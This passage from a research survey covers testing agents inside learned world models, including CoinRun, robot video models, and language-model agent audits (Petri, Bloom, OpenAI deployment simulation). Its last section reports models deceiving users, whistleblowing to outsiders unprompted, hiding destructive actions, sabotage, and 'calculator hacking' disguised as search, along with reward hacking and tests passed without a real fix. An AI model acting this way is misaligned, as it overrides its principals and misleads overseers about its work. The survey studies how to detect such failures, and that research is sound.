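where $s(x)$ is the policy's true shortfall and $e(x)$ is the error that the model adds. A search for the largest $\hat{s}(x)$ will find scenes where the policy really fails, but it will also find scenes where the model is badly wrong. In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 scenes and the policy fails in ten of them. The model shows all ten failures, but it also garbles 3% of the other scenes so badly that the policy seems to fail there. The search then flags about 40 scenes, and three-quarters of them are false alarms. If the search goes on to edit those scenes to make the failures look worse, it may mostly discover which edits the model handles badly.

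Scoring the flagged scenes again with new random seeds removes the ones that looked bad by chance. It doesn't remove false alarms caused by the model's errors, because the same model will usually make the same error again. To catch those, the tester needs to check the scenes in a model with different errors or in the real environment.

Searching a model for failures exaggerates them, which wastes the tester's time. Training a policy inside a model has the opposite bias, because it favours behaviour that the model scores highly, even when the score is too high. Dreamer trains its policies this way, so if the tester evaluates one in the same world model, the overrated behaviour will still look good. A second model trained on the same recordings could catch some of these errors if its own errors were different, but it would not help with a coin on a ledge if the recordings contained no such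 coin.

### Mild visual changes and a weak alarm

Maes and colleagues also tested learned models on the kind of edits a tester would make. In Push-T, a planner used each model to predict the results of possible actions, then chose the actions predicted to bring the scene closest to a goal image. LeWM and PLDM learned their encoders along with the rest of the model, while DINO-WM used an existing image encoder that stayed fixed. The researchers changed one visual property at a time and recorded how often the planner succeeded.

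| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour cut the success rate of LeWM and PLDM from about half to 6%. Background colour does not affect how the block moves, which suggests the problem is in the encoder, but the test measured only the whole system's success. Changes in size or shape are harder to interpret because they can alter how the agent and the block make contact. DINO-WM's success rate fell little when the agent or the block changed colour, but it was only 20% in the unedited scenes, so it had little room to fall.

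The unedited scenes were probably harder than those in the main Push-T comparison, where LeWM reached 94%. Even so, the drops suggest that painting a coin into a frame or laying a coloured cloth on a table may itself stop the model from making useful predictions. The planner had no separate policy and acted on the model's errors, so these results can't show whether a model and a policy would fail in different scenes.

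Prediction error is the obvious signal for when to distrust a rollout, and Maes and colleagues checked whether it predicted failure. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, which ranged from the expert recordings used for training to random play with colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds all changed. The model's error rose as the settings became less familiar. With both LeWM and PLDM, however, the errors for successful and failed attempts within each setting largely overlapped. A tester could therefore use a high error to recognise an unusual scene, but not to predict whether the planner would fail in it.

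Prediction error has two further drawbacks as a warning sign in CoinRun. Calculating it requires comparing a prediction with what really happened, so the tester can't calculate it for an imagined rollout. And if the error is averaged over the whole image, a missing coin will barely change it.

### Using imagined behaviour to find a wrong objective

The most favourable evidence comes from research that uses imagined behaviour to correct a learned reward function. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method for users who can recognize good behaviour but can't write down a reward. The method generates hypothetical behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A set of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and an agent then plans with the predicted reward.

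ReQueST looks for four kinds of behaviour to show the user:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may expose a reward that is too generous
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of unsafe states
- behaviour that differs most from anything the user has already labelled.

For each kind, it searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

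$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_{\phi}(\tau).$$

Here $J$ measures how well the trajectory fits the description, and $p_{\phi}(\tau)$ is its likelihood under a model of the environment. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the search closer to behaviour to which the model assigns high likelihood.

One ReQueST experiment comes close to what a tester would want in CoinRun. An agent had to cross a square from the lower left to a goal region, and there was a trap towards the upper right. The reward networks first learned from examples of the agent moving up and to the right until it reached the goal. They then predicted high reward for going further in this direction, even beyond the goal, which resembles the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right. When ReQueST searched for the highest predicted reward, it produced examples in the upper right corner. The user labelled these as neutral, which corrected the networks'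 predictions.

In the test, the agent started in that corner, with the trap between it and the goal. With ReQueST, it never entered the trap. The comparison methods were limited to feedback on behaviour that had occurred in the training environment, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

Two features of the experiment made success easier. The "users" were programs that read the labels from the true reward function, so the labels were always correct. The researchers also wrote the rules of movement by hand and let the search jump to any position in one step, so the environment model had no gaps near the trap.

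The other two experiments also do not test a model that lacks the situations the objective gets wrong. In one, a classifier had labels only for handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and had to learn to recognize 0 to 4, but the image generator had already trained on all ten digits. The other used a learned model of a car-racing game, but the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. Reddy and colleagues show that imagined situations can expose a wrong objective when the model can produce them.

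$\lambda$ is hard to set for CoinRun. In the racing game, a free search produced trajectories that made no sense to a viewer, even when $\lambda$ was high. The researchers got better results by starting from real recorded states and allowing only what the model predicted would follow. In the navigation task, by contrast, the search had to ignore realism to reach the trap. If every recorded coin is beside a wall, a coin on a ledge will have a low likelihood, and the penalty that keeps out nonsensical trajectories will also steer the search away from the scene the tester needs. A tester could supply the unusual first frame and apply the penalty only to later frames, but this still relies on the model to keep the coin in place.

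Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced the automatic search with a person. Their method, DROPJ, also starts with a world model trained on recordings. A user plays inside the model for a few minutes and can drive dangerously without any real risk. The user then compares pairs of short clips from that session, chooses the better one and can give a safety reason for the choice. For clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the reward model predicts the choice as

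$$p(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^0)}+e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is a clip's total predicted reward. The safety reason changes the probability that the model trains towards. In one example from the paper, an ordinary preference has a target of 0.75, and a preference based on the other option being unsafe has a target of 1. For a single pair, the first target is met when the two totals differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The second keeps pushing them further apart, so unsafe behaviour ends up with a much lower reward.

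Kazantzidis and colleagues worked with real users in the racing game and in a harder version with potholes and other cars. They report that having the user generate the clips took much less computing time than other strategies and could also improve the deployed agent's performance. Safety reasons could make the agent safer in the ways users cared about, though this sometimes reduced its performance or made it less safe in other ways.

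A person playing for a few minutes exploits a model's flaws less than an optimizer does, and can notice when the picture stops making sense. People also try things that nobody has put into an objective function. But they can only judge what the model generates. If a user steers the imagined car into another one and the recordings contain no collisions, the model has no examples from which to predict what happens next.

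### The missing CoinRun experiment

A brief literature search found no published experiment that ran an agent inside a learned model of CoinRun with the coin moved, whether the model was part of the agent, as in Dreamer and MuZero, or trained separately. A more thorough search might find one.

The moved-coin results described so far come from the real game. *CoinRun* (2023), which reports on the ACE method, gives further results. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50%. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down indefinitely and ignored the coin to its left. Even if a world model predicted the standard agent's success rate perfectly, a tester who saw only the score might conclude that the agent was a mediocre coin collector, so the test has to record what the agent does after it misses the coin.

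The experiment would be fairly simple, because the real game can check every imagined rollout. A researcher could carry it out as follows.

1. Train several Dreamer agents on CoinRun, with the coin away from the wall in a different share of levels for each, such as 0%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%.
2. Run each finished agent in the real game with the coin moved, and record the levels in which it runs past the coin to the end.
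3. Give the first frames of those levels to the agent's own world model, with the coin in view, and let the policy continue in imagination.
4. Compare each imagined rollout with the real one. Note whether the coin was missing from the decoded first frame, disappeared later, responded wrongly to contact or led to a wrong reward prediction.
5. Repeat the imagined rollouts with a model trained on coins in all positions, to find out which errors come from the missing data.

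Step 2 is necessary because a Dreamer agent might not misgeneralize in the same way. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. found the failure with two learning algorithms, but Dreamer also trains its encoder to reconstruct the image, which could make its policy more sensitive to the coin. If the policy learned to collect moved coins, the researcher could train a world model on recordings of an agent that ignores them.

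The most important result would be the fraction of real failures that also appear in the agent's imagined rollouts. To measure the blind spot shared by the model and the policy, the researcher would compare the model's accuracy in levels where the policy fails with its accuracy in equally unusual levels where the policy succeeds. If the model is equally accurate in both, its errors are a general weakness that better training might fix. If it is much less accurate where the policy fails, a search that finds no failures is weak evidence about the policy's goal.

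The agents trained with small shares of moved coins would be the most informative. The grid-world result suggests that a model may ignore a noisy cause even when a few per cent of its data contradict the simpler explanation. But a policy can start to follow the coin when only 2% of its training levels have one in a random place. If both findings hold for Dreamer in CoinRun, its world model might learn to represent moved coins only after its policy had learned to collect them.

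## Robot policies tested in separately trained video models

An agent's own world model can lack the scenes in which its policy goes wrong, because both learned from the same experience. A video model trained mostly on other footage may not have that gap. Its training footage probably includes many kitchen brushes, even if the robot policy under test has never handled one. Robotics researchers have good reason to try such models, because tests on real robots are slow and a policy's mistakes can break things or hurt people.

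### Google DeepMind's tests in Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Choromanski and colleagues checked imagined rollouts against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They built their world model by further training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on a large set of robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a sequence of planned robot poses, the model generates the images that would follow. It generates four views at once (from above, from the side and from each wrist) because one camera may see what another misses.

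The policies were eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs one second of arm movements at a time. The model learned by imitating recordings, collected over a year, of people remotely operating two-armed robots.

The researchers began with familiar scenes, using five tasks (such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box) and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors, and others were in a different language. The video model ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were too low. A developer could use them to pick the better of two policies, but not to find out how often either would succeed.

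The researchers ran five policies in scenes changed in four ways: with a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object to handle. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the model predicted that toys of either size would hurt performance least, the cloth more and a new object most. The real trials largely confirmed this order.

To measure the agreement, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation:

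$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate under condition $i$, and $\hat R_i$ is the predicted one. For each condition, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The score is the average of these differences, so a perfect ranking scores 0. The score for the best policy was 0.06. A model would get that score if it swapped two of the four kinds of change, with real success rates 12 percentage points apart, and ordered everything else correctly. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and real rates follow a straight line, was 0.86.

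The correlation is based on only four points, one for each kind of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The researchers also compared different policies under the same kind of change, which adds some support. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results for cloths and toys. With new objects, every policy did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

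### The brush and the banana

The behavior closest to a proxy goal in the study also appeared with new objects. When told to put an unfamiliar pink kitchen brush in a bowl, the robot instead approached the banana from the original task. Approaching a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction accounted for a significant portion of the best policy's failures with new objects.

The case resembles CoinRun in some ways. The goals "move the object in the instruction" and "move the familiar object" call for the same behaviour as long as the instruction names the familiar object in the scene, but they call for different behaviour in the brush example. The arm also headed for a definite target, which a policy that had simply broken down would be unlikely to do.

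However, the policy learned from demonstrations and not from a reward, so the intended goal has to be inferred from what the demonstrators were trying to do. The policy may also be unable to match the words "pink brush" to an object, in which case it might choose the banana even if its goal were to follow every instruction. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would count as goal misgeneralization only if the policy could move the brush after a little extra tuning.

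A tester could replace the banana with a second unfamiliar object and see which object the robot picks. If the robot reliably chose the brush, that would show it can match the words to the object, and the banana's familiarity would be the likely reason for the original mistake. If it chose at random, the problem would be that it doesn't recognize the brush.

The brush result comes from generated video. The real trials confirmed that new objects lowered success more than any other change, but the study doesn't report how often the real robot reached for the wrong object. A tester could partly check without hardware whether errors in the video caused the wrong reach. The policy chooses its first second of movement from the starting images, before the video model has predicted anything. If the arm already turns towards the banana in that second, later errors in the video can't be the cause.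 But the starting images were also partly generated, so they could still have misled the policy.

It is also unclear how much the video model's training data differed from the policies'. Choromanski and colleagues state that the policies had not seen the new objects in training, but they do not say whether the robot recordings used to train the video model contained them. They describe the familiar scenes as similar to the training data of both the policies and the video model. If the two learned from much the same robot recordings, they could make the same errors about grasping and contact, even if Veo had learned from other footage what a brush looks like.

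### Searching for unsafe behaviour

The researchers also used the video model for predictive red teaming, or looking for a policy's dangerous behaviour before it occurs on hardware. In an earlier version, which Majumdar and others published in 2025, a tester edits the starting image and uses anomaly detection to estimate how the policy will perform. This requires no rollout, but an anomaly score, unlike a video, can't show whether the robot would freeze or competently do the wrong thing.

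Choromanski and colleagues left out instructions that are dangerous whatever the policy does, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject them. They kept scenes in which safety depended on how the robot carried out the request. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the imagined robot touched a person's hand as it reached. In another, the imagined robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour.

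The laptop case may be closer to a proxy goal than the banana case is. "Close the laptop" and "close the laptop without damaging it" call for the same movement when nothing is in the way, but for different movements when the scissors are. The policy might instead have failed to detect the scissors, which would be a perception problem. Even so, an imagined rollout revealed competent but unwanted behaviour, which a hardware test then confirmed.

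A few confirmed examples can't show how reliable the search is. The study doesn't report how many alarming videos showed behavior that didn't occur on hardware, or how many dangers the video model missed. Google developed the policies, the video model and the image editor, so independent replication would make the results more convincing.

The researchers acknowledge that the model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. They left automatic scoring and consistent videos of a minute or more to future work.

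### Steering a video towards failure

An ordinary imagined rollout shows one of many possible futures. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans and the beans spill one time in ten, a single video will probably show no spill. *StressDream*, from June 2026, looks for the spill by adjusting the noise the video is generated from to raise the failure score a vision-language model gives it.

The difficulty is to change the noise without ruining the video. For the robot model in the study, the noise $\epsilon$ is a list of $D=57{,}600$ random numbers. The length of such a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is almost always close to $\sqrt{D}=240$. The model learned to make videos only from noise like this, so the method adds a term to the score that falls as the length moves away from 240:

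$$-\big(\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2-\sqrt{D}\big)^2.$$

Two more terms penalize patterns in the numbers that would be unlikely in random noise. The method calculates how the finished video would have to change to raise the failure score, then moves the noise in that direction. This takes less computation than tracing the effect of each number through all 50 steps of video generation. For robot videos, the method repeats this update ten times.

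The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random in 20% of time steps. Because they knew the simulation's rules, they could work out which of 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering commands could take the car into a forbidden circle. The method flagged most of the unsafe combinations and few of the safe ones. Without the terms that keep the noise realistic, it raised many more false alarms.

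The robot test used Ctrl-World, a video model for robot arms, on six tasks that included stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. The model received the starting images and the robot's actual actions from 100 recorded failures, and people judged whether the generated videos showed a failure. Recall, the share of real failures that the videos reproduced, was 54% without steering, which means that ordinary rollouts turned nearly half of the failures into successes. Steering raised recall to 94%.

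Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a method that always imagined failure would score 100%. *StressDream* also produced failures for some attempts that had succeeded. The researchers argue that many of these attempts were risky and happened to go well. This is plausible, but confirming it would take repeated trials of the same movements.

A second experiment gives the argument some support. The researchers retrained a robot policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, but gave a tenth of the usual weight to demonstrations that failed in the steered videos. The policy succeeded in 71% of its trials, compared with 39% when every demonstration had equal weight. Such a large improvement would be surprising if the imagined failures were unrelated to real risk.

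The recall test replayed fixed actions, so no policy reacted to the generated images. In a closed loop, each change to the video could also change what the policy does next. The current method steers a long rollout one segment at a time, so it may miss failures that occur only after several unlikely events in a row.

Steering can only reveal outcomes that the video model already represents. The researchers demonstrated this with two versions of a driving model. Steering could make the version trained on recorded collisions show a crash, but it failed to produce a convincing crash in the version trained without collisions. In one example, the other car disappeared from the scene instead.

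This limit prevents some false alarms. The method made beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, and it didn't spill sticky sweets that were unlikely to fall out. But a driving policy about to cause a crash could look safe in a model that had never learned what a crash looks like. The disappearing car resembles a coin that vanishes from a ledge, because in both cases the model replaces an unfamiliar situation with a familiar one.

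The search is also slow. Current video models can take several minutes per rollout, and steering requires many generations. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 human hours for 2,500 trials on a real robot, or 2.4 minutes per trial, so a single imagined rollout may save no time. Running many rollouts at once without human supervision does save time, and researchers can also test dangerous scenes without risking injury.

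### Locating the point where a policy fails

A policy may handle a bottle reliably at one angle and fail every time at a slightly different one. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether video models reproduce such boundaries between success and failure. They fine-tuned each of seven models on expert demonstrations from the test environments before evaluating it.

The main boundary test used 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes from RoboTwin, an exact simulator of two-armed robots. The scenes in each pair differed by a small change to one object, which had sharply altered a policy's success rate in the simulator. Each video model then ran the same policy ten times in each scene. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the model understated the change in success rate.

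In one pair, the robot had to adjust a bottle. The policy succeeded in every simulator run with the bottle turned 60 degrees from its original position, and failed in every run at 80 degrees. Four video models predicted that success would rise between these angles, and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a fall, but of only 20 percentage points instead of 100. With ten runs per angle, a 20-point fall means two extra failures, which could easily happen by chance. None of the seven models would have given a developer a strong reason to avoid the larger angle.

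The comparisons behind the 95.2% figure are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. The researchers also chose pairs with large changes, so even a model whose predictions didn't depend on the scene would have understated the change in nearly all of them. The direction of the change is a more informative test, because guessing would get it right about half the time. The table shows how often the models got the direction right for each kind of change.

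| Change to the object | Best video model | Worst video model | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 49.1% | 100% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 25.6% | 95% |
| Size | 75.8% | 28.8% | 100% |

Some scores are below 50% partly because predictions of no change count as wrong. The simulator almost always reproduced the direction of its own changes (last column), so randomness in the policies doesn't explain the models' errors. A model's accuracy also depended on what had changed. Ctrl-World was the most accurate model in the size tests but got the direction right in only 35.9% of the orientation tests.

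The models did worse in LIBERO, a simulator of single-armed robots, where none of the six models tested got the direction right more than 17.5% of the time. A model can also miss a boundary by predicting too little success on both sides of it. When a book's rotation was changed from 40 to 50 degrees, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. Zhang and colleagues measured these boundaries only in simulators, so the results don't show how well the models would locate a boundary on a real robot.

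### When the video model invents the wrong target

A tester looking for wrong goals also needs the policy to fail in the imagined rollout for the same reason it would fail in reality. Zhang and colleagues distinguish planning failures, where the robot chooses the wrong target or does things in the wrong order, from execution failures, where it attempts the right step but does it badly. In their cloth example, the robot dropped the cloth, which is an execution failure, but in the video model it went for the basket, which looked like a planning failure.

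This makes the brush and banana case harder to interpret, because it is also a generated video of a robot going for the wrong object. The reference run revealed the mistake about the basket, but the Veo study reports no equivalent check for the banana. A policy reacts to the images it receives, so a badly generated cloth or brush might be enough to send the robot towards a different object.

Such errors were common enough to distort estimates of how often policies fail. Across 20 RoboTwin tasks, the rates of planning and execution errors in the video models differed from those in the simulator by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two runs of the simulator differed by only 6. The video models were also less reliable than a repeated simulator run for identifying which policies had more planning failures. The average correlation with the simulator across five policies ranged from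 −0.12 to 0.46 for the video models, compared with 0.80 for repeated simulator runs.

The video models could also show a policy failing at a different step than it did in the simulator. In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the video model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who trusted the videos would have tried to improve placing, even though most of the policy's simulator failures came from grasping.

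The researchers also compared generated videos with real runs of a G1 humanoid robot, which swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The models' estimates of how often planning and execution failed were off by an average of 9 to 24 percentage points. A2World best reproduced the differences in how policies failed at sweeping, with a correlation of 0.51, but its correlation for collecting clothes was −0.21. A developer would therefore need to validate a video model on the specific task before using it to explain why a policy failed.

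### Why the Veo and *WorldFailBench* results can both hold

The same video model could do well in the Veo tests and badly in *WorldFailBench*. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90%, 80%, 60% and 20% of trials under four kinds of change, and a model predicts 48%, 46%, 42% and 34%. The predictions are in the right order, and they rise in a straight line with the real rates, so the correlation is 1. But the predicted rate falls only 14 points from the easiest condition to the hardest, while the real rate falls 70.

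The Veo test is also easier than a boundary test because its success rates for each kind of change average results across tasks and scenes, so errors in individual scenes can cancel out. A boundary test compares two versions of one scene, between which an object may have moved by only four centimetres.

These differences don't explain everything, because Zhang and colleagues found that the models also compared policies less reliably than repeated simulator runs did in unedited scenes. Across five policies in RoboTwin, the average correlation between predicted and simulator success rates ranged from −0.31 to 0.60, while repeated simulator runs gave 0.94. They calculated the correlation separately for each task before averaging, which is stricter than comparing success rates over all tasks combined.

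Differences in the models and tasks probably explain some of the remaining gap. The Veo policies received four camera views and had eight seconds to complete tasks that were mostly pick-and-place. The RoboTwin policies received one view, and some tasks required the robot to move three objects in turn, which gives prediction errors more time to build up. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Veo, so it is unknown whether that model would have detected the bottle's critical angle.

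A search for wrong goals doesn't usually require such a precise boundary. Moving a coin or adding a brush is a large change, and the tester mainly wants to know what the policy pursues afterwards. The Veo results suggest a video model can help identify which large changes cause problems. The errors in *WorldFailBench* are a reason to confirm the apparent goal on hardware or in an exact simulator before correcting it.

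### The tendency to imagine success

Several studies found that video models show success too often. Without steering, the robot model in *StressDream* missed 46% of the recorded failures. Quevedo and colleagues' model greatly overestimated how often a noisy policy would succeed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also say in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* that earlier robot world models struggle to produce realistic failures.

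The training data are a likely cause. If nearly every recording shows an expert closing a gripper around an object and lifting it, a model may learn that the object rises whenever the gripper does. It could then show a successful lift even when the gripper has missed the object.

Video models can also underestimate success. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, and some predictions for LIBERO were far too pessimistic. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, one policy failed to grasp the can in 18% of simulator runs, but DreamDojo predicted this failure in every run. Faults in the video can cause such errors, because even a good policy can't finish the task if the object melts or disappears in the gripper.

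A video model's errors in both directions can cancel out and make it look accurate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 scenes, and the model turns 20 of the 40 failures into successes and 20 of the 60 successes into failures. The predicted success rate is still 60%, but the model is wrong about 40 scenes, and a search would miss half of the policy's failures. A developer therefore needs to know how many known failures the model reproduces, as well as how accurately it predicts the overall success rate.

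### Training on failures

One remedy is to train video models on failures as well as successes. The driving model in *StressDream* could show a crash only after training on collisions. *StressDream* also trained a robot model on 100 to 250 recordings per task, including failed attempts. Ordinary rollouts from this model still reproduced only 54% of the failures in the test, so training on failures didn't remove the bias by itself.

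Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called WMBench from 2,989 robot recordings across eight tasks. About half were human demonstrations, and the rest were a policy's own attempts, including failures. The researchers concluded that a model's usefulness for testing policies depends more on following the robot's actions faithfully over a long rollout than on producing realistic images. They then trained a model, GigaWorld-1, using more than 12,000 hours of data, and report that it outperformed strong competitors by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement with real results. However, they tested it on their own benchmark and changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much the failures helped.

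Their scoring system also gives limited credit for getting the cause of a failure right. People rated each generated rollout from 0 to 3 and reserved the two highest scores for rollouts with the same outcome as the real one. The video of the robot grasping the basket would probably get a 2, because the task failed in both the generated and real rollouts. A developer who selected video models by this score could choose one that predicts when a policy will fail but shows the wrong cause.

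Recordings of failures are probably most useful for teaching a model about slips, spills and collisions. A robot that should put the brush in the bowl but puts the banana there instead makes an ordinary successful movement with the wrong object, and expert demonstrations contain many such movements. A model trained mostly on successes might therefore show this kind of failure more accurately than a dropped cup. The RoboTwin results slightly support this idea. Four of the seven models preserved differences between policies better for planning failures than for execution failures, although none matched a repeated simulator run on either.

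Training the video model on the tested policy's own failures also requires finding those failures first, so a developer with recordings of the robot taking the banana instead of the brush already knows about the problem. Recordings from older policies could help if the new policy makes similar mistakes. If no earlier policy has pursued a particular wrong goal, wide coverage of objects and scenes may matter more than a large collection of failures. The training data would need to include enough examples of robots handling brushes, bananas and laptops for the model to predict what happens when a policy picks the wrong object or overlooks something in its way.

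## Language-model agents tested in environments simulated by another model

Many language-model agents work in environments made entirely of text. They read emails, edit files and run programs by writing requests, known as tool calls, and each tool returns text. Another language model can therefore simulate the whole environment without generating video.

To set up such a test, a developer gives the second model a description of a scene, such as a company whose files contain something suspicious. The second model writes the user's opening message. When the agent asks to open a file, the second model makes up the contents, and the agent acts on what it reads. This is the same closed loop as an imagined rollout in CoinRun or a robot kitchen. The agent is the policy and the second model is the world model, although usually nobody has trained it specifically for that role.

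ToolEmu introduced this way of testing agents for safety in 2023. A language model simulates the tools, so the tester needs a description of each tool but not a working copy, and the agent can attempt destructive actions without doing real damage.

### Auditing tools

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) extends the simulation to users and whole organizations. A researcher writes a short scenario, and an "auditor" model plays everyone and everything the agent deals with. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so it searches for bad behaviour as well as simulating the environment. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. The researcher has to come up with the scenarios because the models Anthropic used were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch.

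Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour at once. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that generates many scenarios around one behaviour and measures how often that behaviour occurs.

Anthropic also runs audits of this kind before it releases its own models, and reports them in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes the audit of 2,300 sessions per model reported in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

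| Audit | Scenarios | What the judge scored | Simulator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri's first release, 14 models | 111 | 36 aspects of behaviour | Five models from three companies | The same five models |
| Bloom's first results, 16 models | 100 per behaviour, generated three times | Four behaviours | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | About 1,150 | About 30 aspects of behaviour | An investigator model | A separate judge model |

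In the Petri audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 often deceived users, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall scores. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the system card, reports that the card's audit found no case in which the final Mythos Preview took a destructive action and failed to disclose it. The audit had found several such cases in earlier versions of the model and in Claude Opus 4.6.

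These scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a behaviour will occur in real use. Anthropic points out that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios, many of which aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored.

### Wrong goals, mistakes and obeyed instructions

Much of what these audits find is obedience to harmful instructions rather than a wrong goal in the CoinRun sense. For example, an agent might help a simulated user plan a crime, and one of Bloom's four behaviours is sabotage that the agent has been told to carry out.

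The closest match to CoinRun is a Petri experiment on whistleblowing. Anthropic placed agents in fictional organizations, gave them routine work such as summarizing documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some agents reported the organization to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then removed the wrongdoing. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents described this as safe but included messages about keeping it quiet. Agents still sometimes tried to expose the company, though less often.

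The goals "prevent serious harm" and "expose anything that looks like a cover-up" call for the same action when a company is dumping poison but different actions when it is dumping water, so the edited scene is a distinguishing situation. The agents also acted competently, finding the documents and contacting someone.

An agent may instead have misread the documents, which would be a factual mistake. A tester could check by asking it afterwards whether the water was harmful. If it answered no, misreading would be an unlikely cause. Anthropic suggests that the agents may have treated the scene as fiction and done what the story seemed to require, in which case the same agent might leave a real company alone.

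The auditor can also create the behaviour it is looking for. In some early whistleblowing runs, the agent raised its concern with the user and waited for instructions. The auditor then asked leading questions about whether any authorities should know. An agent that contacts a regulator after such a hint is following a suggestion, so the run is weak evidence of the agent's own goals.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their tool, Bloom, could find behaviour known to be there. They gave ten models hidden instructions, each to behave in a different odd way, such as becoming steadily more excitable. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the unaltered models. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the unaltered model already promoted itself about as much. A CoinRun tester could check a search the same way, using an agent trained to reach the wall. The test of Bloom is easier, though, because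 a model following a written instruction may show its quirk more readily than one that picked up a wrong goal in training.

### Comparing simulated behaviour with real use

Anthropic ran the whistleblowing experiment only in simulated organizations. The best evidence on whether simulated behaviour matches real behaviour comes from OpenAI, which can compare its predictions with records of how people use its models.

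Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. They replayed each session up to its last turn, then had a model continue as the agent while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. When the agent was also GPT-5.4, the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. This supports using a model to simulate tools, but the comparison covers only overall rates, so failures that occur only in simulation can offset real failures that the simulation misses.

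The researchers got this result only after giving the simulator access to the original session, a database of real tool responses, read-only network services and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. With the code, the simulator could run many commands and return their actual output. Another model then tried to tell simulated continuations from real ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these resources and in 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

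The same study also tested ordinary chat by having a new model write the next response to the beginnings of real conversations, so the users weren't simulated. The researchers' automated search would have found "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The behaviour later appeared in real use, which makes it the clearest confirmed finding here. However, Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in how training assigns reward, so it isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

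A simulation can reveal a failure but underestimate how often it occurs. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the real rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

Developers can also base a simulation on a real failure. After incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a simulation of one incident and ran newer models in it. This checks whether a known problem persists, but it can't reveal the problem before it first occurs.

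### When the simulator, judge and agent share an error

Suppose a coding agent wrongly predicts that a clean-up command will delete only temporary files, when it also deletes customer records. If the simulator has learned the same error, its output will show only the temporary files gone, so the agent will carry on and the judge will detect no harm. A CoinRun model that makes the coin reappear beside the wall is another example of this kind of shared error.

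An error that the judge shares with the agent is more likely to hide a wrong goal. For example, an agent might aim to make a program's tests pass rather than to fix the fault. A judge trained in a similar way could also treat passing tests as success, just as the CoinRun agent's critic treated reaching the end wall as success.

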